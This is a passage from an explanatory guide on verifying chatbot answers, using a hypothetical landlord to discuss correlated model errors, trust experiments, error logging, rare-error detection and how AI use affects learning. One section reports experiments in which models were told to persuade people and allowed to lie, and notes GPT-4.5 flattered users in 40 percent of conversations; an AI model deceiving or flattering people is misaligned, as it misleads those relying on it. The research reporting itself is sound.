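Rereading the answer is the easiest check because the landlord doesn't have to leave the chat. It can reveal a contradiction or a conflict with something she knows, but it can't reveal a wrong deadline if she has never seen the right one, and it may even make the wrong one seem truer.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, people who accepted more of the errors kept going back to the chatbot's answer and copied whole sections from it. Those who accepted fewer read the task carefully at the start and worked more independently after checking the answer. This shows that frequent attention to the answer is no sign of careful checking. It doesn't prove that going back caused the mistakes, since anyone who has already decided to copy an answer will return to it often.

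### A second model is not an independent source

Another quick check is to put the question to a different company's chatbot. It would work well if the two made unrelated mistakes, but models tend to give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two large collections of multiple-choice results:

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both models were wrong | Expected by chance |
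|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace after the researchers accounted for other factors. Choosing a model from a different company therefore helps only a little. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so the problem won't necessarily shrink as models improve.

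Some of this agreement may come from faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and the researchers will count it as a shared mistake. This could matter most for questions that every model gets wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 such questions in a set of more than 12,000, and on one of them all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. But faulty questions would have to be very common to explain agreement of 60 percent across all the errors on Helm.

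Comparing two chatbots' answers exposes fewer errors when the chatbots make the same mistakes. In an invented example, each chatbot gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about four questions and would give the same wrong answer to only one or two. Comparing their answers would then expose more than 90 percent of the first chatbot's errors. If instead both were wrong on 12 questions and gave the same wrong answer to 60 percent of those, as on Helm, they would share about seven wrong answers, and comparing their answers would expose only 64 percent of the first chatbot's errors. About 9 percent of the answers on which they agreed would be wrong, compared with 2 percent if their errors were independent.

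Agreement among models may be even less reassuring in law. On the Colombian multiple-choice questions, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. The vote included some weak models and still beat 11 of the 15, so Manrique and colleagues go too far when they conclude that voting does not help. Voting would help someone who didn't know which model to use, but not someone already using one of the best four.

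The landlord can still use a second chatbot as an easy way to catch an error. If it gives a different deadline, at least one of the chatbots is wrong. She should open the ordinance even if both give 45 days.

### What people do in practice

People say they check AI output much more often than researchers see them do it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75 percent said they checked at least sometimes and 13 percent said they always did. Only 25 percent mentioned comparing the output with another source, though others may have done so without mentioning it. Another 11 percent described checking when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which, as the researchers point out, misses errors that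 look normal.

Other surveys report even higher figures. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6 percent of users said they cross-checked AI output against outside sources. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6 percent of university students said they verified AI output, but they reported less progress in judging its accuracy. A student who doesn't understand the subject may open a source and still not learn whether the claim is true.

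Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from the nine chatbots, without mentioning the references, and recorded what they clicked. Click rates stayed below 25 percent for every chatbot and were about 12 percent for ChatGPT, yet the students' average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample was small, and the students faced no consequences for being wrong about questions such as why leaves change colour. The survey answers could still be honest, since someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say she checks sometimes.

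At work, whether people use AI for a task can depend on whether they can check the result. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports interviews with 13 interns and junior software developers in Brazil. Most said they gave AI tasks whose results they could review, such as page layouts and automated tests, and kept decisions about business rules and system design for themselves. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". Another, on a financial project, had let AI write a business rule he didn't understand. The client noticed a mistake, and the team had to reverse operations.

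These developers were describing their own habits, and nearly all said that AI makes people dependent but denied that it had happened to them, so they may check less strictly than they claim. Their rule would also be too strict for a learner, who needs to ask about things she doesn't yet know. The landlord can relax it by asking only questions whose answers she can look up, even if she couldn't judge them from memory.

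Deadlines weaken these habits. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) is a study of hackathons, where teams build software in a day or two. Some participants preferred to accept AI code in small pieces they could review, but under time pressure they accepted larger pieces and looked at them less closely. Others couldn't judge the code because they didn't know the subject well enough, and more time would not have been enough to solve that.

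### Does checking cancel the time saved?

One person in the survey by Kelley and colleagues wrote that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI". This can be true for someone who checks everything. Suppose the chatbot saves the landlord 4 minutes on each of 30 questions, or 120 minutes in total. If each check takes 5 minutes, checking all 30 answers takes 150 minutes, so she would have been quicker without the chatbot. If she checks only the six answers that matter most, she spends 30 minutes checking and still saves 90.

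But she has lost a minute on each of those six questions. If she knows she will have to read the ordinance, she may as well start there. The chatbot still saves time if it helps her find the right passage, because confirming a passage is usually quicker than finding it. For example, it might tell her that the law calls a deposit a "security payment".

Some work has no such shortcut. In *What Needs Attention?* (2025), software developers complained that AI output often looks right but is subtly wrong, so checking it takes time. Some said that using AI and correcting its suggestions took longer than doing the task themselves. When a proper check takes as long as the work, it makes sense to do the work without AI rather than use AI and skip the check.

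People responsible for other learners can save time by having one person check material for everyone. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written materials in a university course, recommends that a named tutor check them before students see them, especially in large introductory courses. If a tutor spends an hour checking a handout for 200 students, that is 18 seconds per student. If each student spent five minutes checking it instead, they would spend nearly 17 hours in total, and most would know less about the subject than the tutor. The study also recommends that universities count checking as part of the tutor's paid work, and that tutors log the time they spend and the changes they make to each item, so that the course team can see if the checking becomes careless.

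## Keep a record of how often the model was wrong

Each time the hypothetical landlord looks up a deadline, she learns whether one of the chatbot's claims was true. If she writes the results down, she also learns how often the chatbot is wrong. So far she has had to guess this when deciding what to check. People who never find out whether an AI adviser was right seem to trust a bad one about as much as a good one.

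### Five conversations with a good or bad adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice how reliable an AI is over several conversations. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

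The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer either every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback), and others never did.

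| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Switched after an adviser who was always right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
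| 4 (263 adults) | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, people got feedback and relied much less on the adviser that had always been wrong. In the second, they got no feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference to how much they relied on it. Because the researchers ran these two experiments at different times, they assigned people to feedback or no feedback at random in the third, and found the same pattern. The 10-point difference in favour of the bad adviser in the fourth row could easily be due to chance.

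The percentages differ so much between experiments partly because the fifth question differed. In the first two experiments, it was a question the participant felt unsure about. The researchers estimated that about 40 percent of people would have changed such an answer anyway, but 61 percent switched after watching the adviser fail four times in a row. In the third experiment, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer.

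In the third experiment, feedback made people's trust follow the adviser's record, which left them more vulnerable when an adviser that had always been right made its first mistake. Of the people with feedback, 67 percent gave up a correct answer after the adviser's wrong advice, compared with 38 percent of those without. The margin of error on that difference is about 19 points, based on a rough calculation from the group sizes.

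#### Noticing an error is not enough

People without feedback noticed some errors. In the third experiment, when GPT-4.5 disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they accepted its answer 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. But they didn't carry their doubts over to the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer without concluding that the model was unreliable.

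This resistance also depended on confidence. Across the experiments, the researchers estimated that people who were 90 percent sure of their answer accepted true advice about 17 percentage points more often than false advice, while for people who were 50 percent sure, the difference was about 1 point. A beginner is often nearer 50 percent. High confidence was also a poor guide on these deliberately hard questions, because 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

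Even an accurate opinion of the adviser didn't reliably change what people did. In the first experiment, people with the always-wrong adviser rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them followed it on the fifth question. A general feeling that the chatbot is "bad with local rules" may not change what the landlord does either, so she needs an error rate to use when deciding whether to check its answers.

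#### Human advisers and bare hints

GPT-4.5 was far more persuasive than a one-line hint giving the supposedly correct answer. But with feedback, people learned to discount bad hints as well as bad conversations, so they may just have been learning how often a signal was right, without forming anything like a personal bond with the AI.

In the fourth experiment, some participants advised others. When the adviser disagreed on the first question, people switched to GPT-5's answer 83 percent of the time and to a human's 50 percent of the time. (The paper's summary gives 83 and 65 percent, but those figures also include questions where the adviser agreed with the participant from the start.) Trust in GPT-5 was therefore high before it had any track record, and feedback mainly lowered that trust when the model was wrong.

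A good record helped GPT-5 but not the human advisers, probably because the humans often knew little about the question. Even when they were defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with 5 percent for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Participants didn't know whether their adviser was a person, and 53 percent of those advised by a human thought it was an AI. So although the experiment shows that GPT-5 argued better than a stranger taking the same survey, it doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot over a housing solicitor.

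#### How far the results reach

Jones and colleagues instructed the models to persuade people and allowed them to lie, whereas the landlord's chatbot makes unintentional mistakes and might retract them if she questioned it. The first three experiments used a version of GPT-4.5 from February 2025, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and the fourth used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025. Participants earned no money for right answers, and each had only five short conversations in one session.

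Months of use would give people more chances to learn, but an ordinary chatbot makes far fewer errors than an adviser that is wrong every time, so there are fewer errors to notice. Participants in the experiments also got either perfect feedback or none, whereas everyday feedback is usually late and unclear. If a tenant moves out without complaining, the landlord can't tell whether the chatbot's advice on deposits was right or the tenant didn't know the law either.

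### What to write down

The landlord can get her own feedback by checking a random sample of the model's claims. She numbers each claim as she copies it into her notes, and every Friday she uses a random number generator to pick five from that week. She checks them against the ordinance or another independent source, and for each one she records the date, the model's name and version, the type of question, the claim and whether it was right. If she can't tell whether a claim was right, she records that too, because replacing it with one that is easier to check would bias the sample.

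She should choose the types before she sees any results. A few broad ones are enough, since every extra type leaves fewer checks in each. After eight weeks, her invented record might look like this:

| Type of claim | Random checks | Errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principle | 18 | 0 | 5% |
| Local figure | 12 | 5 | 43% |
| Calculation | 10 | 1 | 17% |

The estimates come from a formula that suits small samples:

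estimated error rate = (errors + 1) ÷ (checks + 2)

This is the average you get if you start by assuming that every error rate is equally likely and update with each check. It never gives zero, which is sensible after only 18 checks. The landlord can use these estimates instead of her guesses when she works out what a check is worth, or whose answer to prefer when she and the chatbot disagree. The estimates are still rough. With 5 errors in 12 checks, the true rate for local figures could be anywhere from about 15 to 72 percent, but even 15 percent is easily enough to justify spending two minutes checking the ordinance.

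### What a record without errors proves

The landlord found no errors in 18 general principles, but that doesn't mean the chatbot makes none. If its error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5 percent. For small values of p, the answer is close to

p = 3 ÷ n

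Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review such trials, recommends it for samples of more than 30. The exact values show how slowly certainty grows:

| Random checks, no errors | The error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
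| 300 | 1% |

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for patients of different ages. If only 10 of the landlord's 30 clean checks were of local figures, she can rule out an error rate above about 26 percent for local figures, compared with 10 percent for all the figures together.

The review guide also includes a check on how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects. If the landlord's checks would find only 80 percent of errors, 30 clean checks count as about 24, and the limit rises from 10 percent to about 12.

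At five checks a week, she would need more than a year to reach 300. A trainer whose 20 trainees each check five claims a week could reach 300 in three weeks by pooling the results, provided the trainees use the same chatbot for similar questions.

### Why suspicious answers give the wrong rate

The checks the landlord has already made would give her a misleading error rate, because she made most of them when an answer looked odd or mattered a lot. Suppose the chatbot gives her 200 answers and 20 are wrong. She is suspicious of 30, checks them and finds 12 errors. Her record shows an error rate of 40 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. It also omits the 170 answers she accepted, including 8 wrong ones that she will act on.

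A record like this can also hide that she has become worse at catching errors. Suppose three months later she is less suspicious, checks only 12 of the next 200 answers and finds 6 errors. Her record shows half as many errors as before, so the chatbot seems to have improved, but it still made 20 and this time she accepted 14 of them.

She should keep checking answers that look wrong or could cost her money, but mark those rows and leave them out of the error rate. On Fridays, she must still draw from all the answers, including ones she has already checked. Otherwise the sample would contain too few errors, and the chatbot would seem more accurate than it is.

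### Start again when the model changes

An error rate applies only to the model version it was measured on. On Artificial Analysis' tests, the Gemini 4 models made up answers so much less often than Gemini 3 Pro that a record from the older model would have been nearly useless for judging the newer ones.

A new model may also behave differently in conversation. Jones and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 the same task and questions, and GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40 percent of conversations, compared with 8 percent for GPT-5. GPT-4.5 also sometimes abandoned a wrong answer it had to defend, which GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations. Someone who had learned to expect a model to give up a wrong answer when questioned would have had to stop relying on that with GPT-5.

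So the landlord starts a new page whenever the version changes or she turns web search on or off. The old page can guide how much she checks in the first weeks, but she shouldn't add the new results to the old totals. For a quick comparison, she can ask the new version the 40 questions from her old random checks. She needs to include the ones the old version got right, because the new version can't do worse than the old one on the six it got wrong.

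### Rare errors are easier to miss

As a model improves, its errors become rarer, which makes them easier to miss when checking by eye. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

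People can miss rare items much more often than common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

People who rarely find a target usually raise fewer false alarms too. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that this suggests they are more reluctant to report a target and also search for less time. In the landlord's error-spotting test, her threshold for flagging an answer would rise. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and instead attribute most of the misses to drifting attention.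 Either way, resolving to be careful probably won't be enough. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* says people have surprisingly little voluntary control over the effect.

This isn't a reason to prefer a worse model, because people can miss a larger share of errors and still miss fewer in total. In 1,000 of Wolfe and colleagues' pictures, people would miss about 35 tools when tools were common and 3 when they were rare. If the landlord's chatbot improves from 20 percent wrong to 1 percent, more errors will get past her only if she becomes more than 20 times as likely to miss each one. That can't happen if she already misses three in ten, since missing all of them would be only about a threefold increase.

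But she becomes less likely to catch the remaining errors just by reading. Her test probably also overstates how well she spots errors, because one in five of its answers was false. If she caught 7 of 10 errors there, she may catch a much smaller share when the chatbot is wrong once in 200 answers. The rarity of errors should matter less when she compares a deadline with the ordinance, because she doesn't have to suspect a mistake first.

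### Planting errors on purpose

Airport screeners rarely see a real gun or bomb, so many countries require a system called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of one into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that didn't. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, though, and outsiders can't easily check because the system's performance data are secret.

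Their own experiments are better evidence that planted targets can work, though on a much simpler task. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. One real display in ten contained a T. Mixing in 50 extra displays that each contained a T, which was circled in red afterwards, helped students find more of the Ts in the real displays. False alarms stayed very rare.

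The benefit didn't spread to other targets. In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target the researchers had planted more often, which may explain the result.

In the fourth experiment, with 81 students, 80 percent of the planted targets were of one kind. Students found 78.9 percent of the real targets of that kind, up from 70.5 percent without planting. For the other kind, the rise from 66.9 to 69.9 percent could have been chance. Planting helped even when students got no feedback, so much of the benefit probably came from targets appearing more often. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because without it people never learn about the planted targets they miss.

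Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in later work. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that breast screening with inserted test cases was no more sensitive than screening by two people.

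#### Would it work for a chatbot's answers?

All of this evidence comes from searching images, so applying it to text is a guess. A trained screener can see a gun in an X-ray, but "45 days" looks normal to someone who doesn't know the rule. Planted errors might keep the landlord looking for mistakes, but they can't give her the knowledge she needs to recognise one. Even if the findings do apply to text, planting wrong deadlines would probably make her better at catching wrong deadlines and do little to help her notice when an answer leaves out an exception.

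Planted errors also have to look natural. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that some of the fake threats projected into X-ray images of bags look artificial, which could undermine the system. The landlord's best source of planted errors is therefore the list of real mistakes in her record, used in roughly the proportions in which they occurred.

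She can't plant the errors herself, because she would know where they were. A friend could take ten of the chatbot's answers each week, add one containing a false claim, and point out the claim as soon as she has marked them, because just reading a false statement can make it seem truer later. A trainer could do the same with trainees' practice material, after telling them that some of it will contain planted errors. The errors must never go into a letter to a real tenant, or into the record of how often the chatbot is wrong.

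Making rare errors common requires planting many false answers. If the chatbot is wrong once in 100 answers, the friend has to add 10 false ones to bring the share up to 10 percent. Early results are also weak evidence about any one person. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* strongly recommends combining data over time before judging a screener. With one planted error a week, the landlord would have only about 13 after three months, so missing two more than a colleague would be almost no evidence of being worse at catching errors.

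## Practise so that the skill stays with you

The hypothetical landlord will recognise a wrong deadline in a chatbot's answer only if she remembers the right one. Whether she does depends on how she practises, and doing well in a session is a poor predictor of what she will remember.

Psychologists separate performance, meaning how well someone does while practising, from learning, meaning the change that remains after a delay and under different conditions. Fan, citing work by Soderstrom and Bjork, notes that either can improve without the other. If the landlord answers 20 questions with the chatbot open and gets 18 right, that is her performance. Her learning is

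unassisted score after a delay − unassisted score before she began

and the 18 appears nowhere in it.

Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for things that make practice feel harder but make the learning last longer. These difficulties include recalling an answer instead of looking at it, and finding and correcting one's own mistakes. Catching a chatbot's error uses both skills. When the landlord reads "45 days", she has to recall unaided that the correct figure is 21, and rereading the ordinance gives her little practice at that. If she once wrote 45 herself and traced the mistake to another city's rule, she also knows where that error comes from. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the programmers who worked without AI ran into more errors and were better at finding faults afterwards, which fits this account.

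### Better practice and worse exams

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave some high-school students a chatbot for maths practice and then took it away. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school took part in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version that gave hints instead of answers and included material from teachers. Fan gives the results relative to the group without AI:

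| Group | Practice problems | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No detectable deficit |

These are relative differences. If the students without AI averaged 60 out of 100 on the exam, 17 percent lower would be about 50.

Students with the hint version (second row) more than doubled their practice scores, yet the published summaries report no gain on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have been wrong about both groups. The experiment supports using hints to avoid most of the harm, but it doesn't show that they work better than a textbook. It also can't separate the protective effect of the hints from that of the teachers' material.

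Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* says that using generative AI makes it harder for students to learn. That is a fair summary for the plain chatbot, but not for the version that gives hints.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people also stop trying. (This is a different team from the one that planted errors in a chatbot's answers.) In three experiments, some participants could use GPT-5 for the first 5 to 12 problems and then lost it without warning for the last three. The researchers had given the model each problem's solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The table shows what happened on the last three problems:

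| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment makes the harm look larger than it is. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could meet that requirement by copying its answers. The group without AI shrank from 163 to 120 and the AI group only from 191 to 185, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance.

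Unaided performance fell in all three experiments, but the loss in persistence appeared clearly in only one experiment besides the flawed one. Fan summarises the whole series with an effect of about 0.42 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), but that is the figure for the reading experiment. The larger second fractions experiment gave 0.20.

Participants earned the same whether they answered or skipped a problem, so they had no financial reason to keep trying. They might have tried harder if a tenant had been waiting for a reply. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. They didn't test this explanation, but if it's right, it would matter to someone who has to read a dull ordinance to the end.

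### A price on asking

If people practise less when help is easy to get, charging a little for help might keep them practising. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested this with 124 people, who used five clues to put six objects in order. Participants worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes with or without a helper, then alone again. The helper was a simple program that was always right and revealed the position of one object per request. Each request cost one group 1.5 cents of their bonus and another group 2.7 cents.

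| | No helper | Help at 2.7 cents | Help at 1.5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | – | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Gain in correct placements per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per problem at the end | 92 | 87 | 112 |

The gains are in the order you would expect if cheap help replaced practice. But the evidence in the first two rows is weak, because the differences pass only a lenient statistical test and final accuracy was about the same in all three groups. The evidence is clearer that people who had cheap help were slower once it was gone.

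Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking improved more, but the number of requests didn't predict improvement. If that reflects cause and effect, the landlord should worry more about how soon she asks than how often. But participants chose how long to wait, and those who waited longer may simply have been more determined.

In both of these studies, the final test came within minutes of losing the help. Fan also describes a randomized experiment with 120 students by Barcaui (2025), which included a surprise test 45 days later. Students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on it than those who had studied traditionally. This result alone doesn't show whether the chatbot users had learned less or forgotten more, but either would hurt someone who needs the law months after studying it.

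### Students who learned more with ChatGPT

Other experiments point the opposite way. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports one run in spring 2025 with 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half of the groups could use any AI tool, and the researchers provided ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and a second, unannounced test a week later.

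Students without access to AI averaged 56.3 percent on the first test. Students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations (Fan cites 0.27). A week later, they were ahead by 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Graders also rated their second essays, written without AI, somewhat higher.

Cheating may explain part of the first gain. More students in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules during the test, and without those students the effect drops to 0.15 standard deviations. Cheating can't explain the second result, because no student reported breaking the rules that week and the supervisors saw no one break them.

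These students' results are not unusual. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments that gave learners some kind of AI and then tested them without it. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.08 to 0.29).

The results may differ from those at the Turkish school because the AI could take over different parts of the work. The Turkish exam tested problem solving, so students lost practice when a chatbot solved the problems for them. The Middlebury tests covered knowledge of a topic, and the students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Most of them used ChatGPT to explain things. The landlord's studies resemble both cases. If a chatbot explains why deposits exist, she may have more time for the ordinance, but if it calculates every deduction, she loses the practice she needs in calculating them herself.

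The Middlebury experiment also kept study time the same for everyone, and Contractor and Reyes warn that students elsewhere may use AI to finish sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) suggests that many do. After ChatGPT's release, students on a maths platform did worse in supervised retention tests on problems that AI solves easily, relative to problems it doesn't. In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on the problems AI solves easily rose by 85 percent relative to the others, most likely because students copied from AI during the test.

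### When reflection leaves a beginner stuck

An AI that gives learners as little help as possible may not serve them well. In a semester-long trial, Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 329 students to AI feedback that told them what to change, feedback that only prompted them to reflect, or a blend of both. The odds that students revised their work were about three times as high with direct feedback as with reflective prompts alone, and the blend did best. Fan concludes that beginners often couldn't turn a reflective question into action.

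If the landlord doesn't know that the law distinguishes wear from damage, asking her "What else might be relevant here?" won't help. But Alsaiari and colleagues measured whether students revised, and a student can accept a correction without learning from it. Fan nevertheless counts the trial among those showing that an AI's design affects how well people later work without it, which is a stronger conclusion than a revision rate supports.

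### What researchers assigned and what learners chose

Much of the advice about good ways to use AI comes from comparing people who chose different ways. In their second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants how they had used GPT-5:

| Reported use | People | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
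| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had access | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The 11 points between hints and answers in the first two rows could come from the kind of person who chose each, so they don't prove that hints are better. The last two rows suggest that differences between people can produce a gap that large. Both groups worked through the same problems without AI help, yet those who had ignored the AI solved 12 points more. They were probably better at fractions or keener to do them, even though all four groups had scored about the same on a three-question test at the start.

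The same caution applies to the study at Middlebury, where Contractor and Reyes report that gains faded among students who had ChatGPT do the writing for them. Those students were 9 percent of the AI users, or about six people.

Experiments that randomly steer people towards one way of using the same tool avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six:

| Steering method | Later test scores, compared with less guided use |
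|---|---|
| Tutor that withholds answers (the Turkish experiment) | 0.18 standard deviations higher |
| Structured sequence of prompts | 0.78 higher |
| Required note-taking | 0.13 to 0.14 higher |
| Written guidance | 0.22 higher in one experiment, no gain in another |
| Scaffolded tutor | No detectable difference |

This is the best evidence that the landlord should do part of the work herself. Four of the six experiments found a benefit, usually a modest one.

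#### The programmers who passed the exam

Selection can make the same habit look harmful in one group and helpful in another. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't observe who used AI, so looked for a pattern that AI use might leave: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after a failure.

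Among 5,283 users who didn't appear on the rosters of two elite contests, those whose pattern was one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to 6 percent of the average gain. Among 1,407 users who did appear on the rosters, the pattern had no clear link to rating gains. Among 67 finalists in one of the contests who had started competing after AI coding tools arrived, a shift towards the pattern went with higher team scores, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

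Both contests have supervised finals without AI, and competitors must qualify for them. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds removed people who had let AI do their practice and kept those who had practised alongside it. Looking only at people who qualified can be misleading. Suppose 100 landlords study with a chatbot, which helps 50 and harms 50, and only the 50 it helped pass a licensing exam taken without AI. Anyone who surveyed the licensed landlords would reach only those the chatbot had helped.

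Yao's own explanation is uncertain too. Contestants on the rosters were more likely than other users to be left out of the analysis for practising too little after ChatGPT's release. Under the loosest rule for including people, the link among roster members also turned negative. The change in practice habits didn't clearly coincide with the arrival of AI tools, and it was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI should have been less useful. The landlord therefore shouldn't copy the study habits of successful people who use AI unless she also knows what happened to the unsuccessful ones.

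### Most trials test skill, and few test error detection

In the final tests of these trials, people solved fractions, answered questions or ordered objects, but never had to judge whether an AI's answer was false. There were often no errors to catch during practice either, since GPT-5 had the solutions to the fractions and the logic-puzzle helper was never wrong. The fault-finding questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz and the month-long news study come closer to testing this skill, but both leave doubt about what caused the results.

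The claim that practice protects against false answers is therefore partly an inference. Research on repeated falsehoods shows that people can know a fact and still accept a statement that contradicts it, so the landlord should practise judging answers as well as recalling them.

### A week of practice

She can fit the following into about an hour a week:

| Day | Task | Chatbot | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
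| Monday | Test on last week's topic and one from about six weeks ago | Off | 15 |
| Tuesday | Attempt three new problems in writing | Off | 20 |
| Tuesday | Ask for a hint where she is stuck, then try again | On | 15 |
| Thursday | Explain each rule in her own words and correct it against the ordinance | Off | 15 |

Suppose one of Tuesday's problems is about a tenant who has burned a hole in a six-year-old carpet. A new one costs 1,000, and the landlord claims the full amount from the deposit. The learner isn't sure this is right, so she tells the chatbot, "Don't tell me the answer. Ask me one question that would help me find it." It asks how long such a carpet normally lasts. She looks up the city's guidance, which in this invented case says ten years, and realises that the tenant owes only for the four years the carpet had left, or 400.

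If the hint hadn't helped, she should have asked for a full explanation and then solved a similar problem alone, because the lesson from Alsaiari and colleagues' trial is that beginners sometimes need direct instruction. She also has to watch for false hints, because her chatbot, unlike the one in the fractions experiments, doesn't have the solutions in its instructions. Hints can't help her work out facts like a deadline, so for those she should read the ordinance, close it and write the number down from memory.

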